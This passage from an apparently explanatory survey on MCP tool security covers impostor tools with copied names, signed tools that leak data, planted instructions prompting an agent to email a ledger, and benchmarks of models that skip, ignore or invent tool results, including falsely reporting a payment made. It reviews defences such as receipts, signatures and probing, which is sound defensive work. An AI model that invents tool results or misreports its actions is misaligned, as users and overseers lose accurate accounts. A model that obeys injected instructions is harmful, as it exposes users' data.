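TAR(t) = Sign(H(def(t)) ‖ version(t) ‖ timestamp ‖ deps(t))

where deps(t) is a hash of the other software that the tool relies on. Before each call, the client would check the signature, compare the definition with the one the user approved, make sure that the version hasn't gone backwards, and compare the dependencies with known good ones. This would catch a currency converter that adds a malicious rule to its description after approval. Acharya and Gupta estimate a delay of under 2 milliseconds, but they haven't built the system. They also note that a server can keep its definition and change what the tool does.

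### Tools with the same name

An agent may also choose the wrong server. In *When Tool Names Are Not Identities*, Anbiaee, Dadkhah and Ghorbani (2026) connected agents to a genuine server and an attacker's server, each offering a tool to fetch a dataset. They varied the name, description and input format of the attacker's tool, and ran each combination 50 times per model.

When the attacker's tool had the same name and description as the real one and accepted the same inputs, GPT-5.4, Qwen3.7 Max and DeepSeek V3 chose it every time. Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in 84% of trials. Claude Sonnet 5 did so in 6% and asked the user which tool to use in the other 94%. Models choosing at random would have picked the attacker's tool about half the time, so an incidental detail, such as the order of the tools, may have determined the choice.

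An attacker's tool with an unrelated name, but with the right inputs and a description that claimed official approval, fooled DeepSeek V3 in 50% of trials and Gemini in 42%. No model chose an attacker's tool that had a copied name and description but the wrong inputs.

Signatures alone wouldn't prevent this, because the attacker's server can sign its replies with its own valid key. The scaffold also needs a rule that supplier lookups go only to the server that holds the accounting company's key. Asking the user, as Claude did, works only if the user can tell the servers apart.

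### Checking a tool by its behaviour

*ProbeID* describes a way to detect changes to a tool that leave its name and description intact. When a company approves a tool, the software records the tool's answers to a bank of test queries. It later repeats a secret selection of those queries and compares the answers. In tests with eight impostors that had copied a tool's description, this method picked the right tool 95.6% of the time, while methods that relied on descriptions did little better than chance.

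The experimenters also tested the check on an agent whose tools had begun to return altered values. It reduced the number of tasks that received at least one wrong value from 15 of 16 to 9 of 16. The remaining errors came from two tools whose test queries did not trigger the altered behaviour. Agents completed every task whether or not the values were right, so measuring task success would not have revealed the problem.

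A full check can take 512 queries, and legitimate tools can also change their outputs. Over eleven weeks, 7 of 59 real tools gave different answers without a change in version number. Three were weather tools with updated content, and three others had changed the form of their error messages. None of the changes was evidence of malice, but a strict check would have required someone to review them.

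### Signed tools and signed calls that do harm

A genuine publisher can also sign malicious software. In *Signed, Sealed, Leaked*, Aun, Alhartomi and colleagues (2026) built a signed tool that reads text from scanned documents using an outside service. Hidden code kept data from earlier calls and added it to later requests to that service, so a request to read an invoice could also send out a salary sheet the tool had read earlier.

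MCPGuard-Dynamic, a defence from Meta that limits which files and destinations a tool can reach, blocked an attempt to send data to an unlisted address in every trial. But the hidden code sent its data to an address that the tool needed for its work, and it succeeded in every trial under all seven configurations.

Germline execution starts the tool in a clean process that never receives user data. For each call, it makes temporary copies of that process, gives each copy only the data that its destination may see, and then discards the copies. Its developers detected no leaks in 153 attack runs, while other defences and a reduced version of germline execution leaked in 5.9–74.5% of runs. Calls that needed one copy took 10–49 milliseconds. The defence protects secrets but doesn't verify the tool's output, so the tool could still return a false account number.

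Signing the agent's own requests has a similar limit. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (Maloyan, 2026) points out that a tool call prompted by a planted instruction goes through the same client as any other call and gets a valid signature. If the payment agent obeys the planted line in version (c), its request to email the ledger is authentic.

Maloyan's version of AttestMCP therefore adds a table of permitted tools and arguments, which the scaffold fixes before the agent reads any untrusted text. The two checks together take under 0.1 milliseconds per call. The table can block the email, but it can't distinguish permitted calls prompted by the user from those prompted by an attacker.

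### Results the model never received

So far the false information has come from outside the model, but a model can also make up a tool result. The payment agent might tell its user that it has paid Acme when it never called the payment tool.

*ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026) tested 19 models on 750 tasks that required a tool, in finance, medicine, law, cybersecurity and real estate. The mock tools returned values that differed from what a model would probably remember, which helped show whether the answer came from the tool. In the table, "skipped" means the model made no valid tool call, "ignored" means it called the tool but didn't use the result, and "invented" means it called the tool and added details that weren't in the result.

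| Model | Skipped | Ignored | Invented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4.3 | 11.8% | 1.7% | 0.1% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 14.2% | 5.5% | 1.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 15.6% | 4.4% | 0.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 17.5% | 4.3% | 2.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28.5% | 5.1% | 1.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20.6% | 30.4% | 1.6% |

Across all 19 models, the rates were 11.8–28.5% for skipping, 0.67–30.4% for ignoring and 0.13–2.42% for inventing. The low rates for inventing don't fully measure how often models claim false results, because the "skipped" group may include answers that falsely claim a lookup took place.

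Soni counts following the tool as correct, even when its value looks wrong, whereas Yang and colleagues' tests counted following an altered tool result as a mistake. A model can do well by both standards only if it can tell which results to trust from something other than how plausible the value looks.

### Receipts for tool calls

*Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026) describes NabaOS, a system that compares an agent's claims with a record of what its tools did. The scaffold runs each call and creates a receipt with an identifier, the tool's name, hashes of the input and output, the time, the number of results, some extracted facts and an HMAC. The model gets the output and the receipt's identifier but not the HMAC key. It must label each claim in its answer with the receipt that supports it.

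The software flags the payment agent's claim to have paid Acme if the agent cites a receipt that doesn't exist. It also flags the agent's report of five unpaid invoices if the receipt records three.

Basu tested NabaOS on 1,200 answers containing inserted errors and 600 clean ones:

| Error in the answer | Share detected |
|---|---|
| A tool call that never happened | 94.2% |
| A false claim that nothing was found | 91.3% |
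| A wrong fact | 89.1% |
| A wrong count | 87.6% |
| A guess presented as a tool result | 82.3% |
| A source that the agent never opened | 78.4% |

Basu reports an overall detection rate of 91%, but the six error types were equally common and their detection rates average 87%. The system wrongly flagged 4% of clean answers and added about 12 milliseconds of delay. The errors were artificial, so real ones may be harder to catch. The method also depends partly on the model's cooperation, and 8% to 15% of answers lacked the required labels.

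An ordinary log would expose an invented call just as well as a signed receipt, provided the model couldn't write to the log. The HMAC signature matters if someone might edit the receipts later, but the formula Basu prints omits the count and the extracted facts, so an edit to either would go unnoticed. Signing every field would fix this.

Receipts can't show that a tool's output is correct, that the agent reasoned well from it, or that a paraphrase kept its meaning. They record what reached the scaffold, so if someone altered an account number on its way from the server, the scaffold would issue a valid receipt for the altered number.

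### Keeping the key away from the agent

If the signing key is in the same process as the agent, malicious code in a plugin could use it to forge receipts. *Epistemic Guard* (Maxwell, 2026) moves the key to a separate program that sits between the agent and its tools. This program signs a receipt for every call and records whether the call succeeded, failed, was invalid or ended in a crash. If a payment call crashes, the money may or may not have been sent, so the receipt can't support a claim that it was.

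The receipts form a chain in which each depends on the one before. In tests, the software rejected all 200 altered receipts and every attempt to replay or reorder entries. The agent must not have another way to act, such as direct command-line access, because actions taken that way leave no receipt.

A small language model then looks for sentences in the agent's answer that claim a completed action, and ordinary code compares them with the receipts. This method was right on 93.2% of 250 test cases. On 60 new cases with live tools, it caught 25 of 26 false claims but also flagged 13 of 34 accurate answers (38%). Six of those false alarms involved tools with unfamiliar names, and seven involved truthful reports that an action had failed.

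Maxwell accepts the false alarms because each one only leads to a second attempt at the answer. But in ordinary use, false alarms would far outnumber real catches. If 1% of answers contained a false claim, the same error rates would give about 39 false alarms for each false claim caught.

### What MCP requires and what is in use

MCP relies mostly on the connection to protect tool outputs. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (2026) explains that a local server runs in the same trusted area as the agent's application, while a remote one relies on the security of an ordinary web service. Encrypting the connection doesn't give later recipients of an output any proof they can check.

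Maloyan and Namiot found that the first version of the MCP specification, from December 2024, had no message authentication, integrity check or replay protection of its own. According to Acharya and Gupta, the specification in early 2026 still didn't require tool definitions to stay fixed, and it left developers to enforce its security principles. Anbiaee and colleagues note that tool names have to be unique only within one server. MCP's security group lists tool identity and changes in behaviour as open problems.

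*MCP Does Not Stand for Misuse Cryptography Protocol* (2025) reports that many developers add signatures or authentication codes themselves, and examines the mistakes they make. Ready-made open-source software includes Maxwell's program and Pipelock, a firewall for agents that issues signed receipts. Both can use AER-1, a common receipt format still in draft. There seems to be no public count of MCP servers that sign their replies.

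Adoption matters because a client that accepts unsigned replies gains little from checking signed ones. During the transition to AttestMCP, clients would by default accept older servers with a warning. A client would raise an alarm if a server that had previously presented valid credentials stopped doing so, but a malicious server that had never presented any would trigger only the usual warning. Maloyan and Namiot expect users to stay in this mode if most servers remain unsigned.
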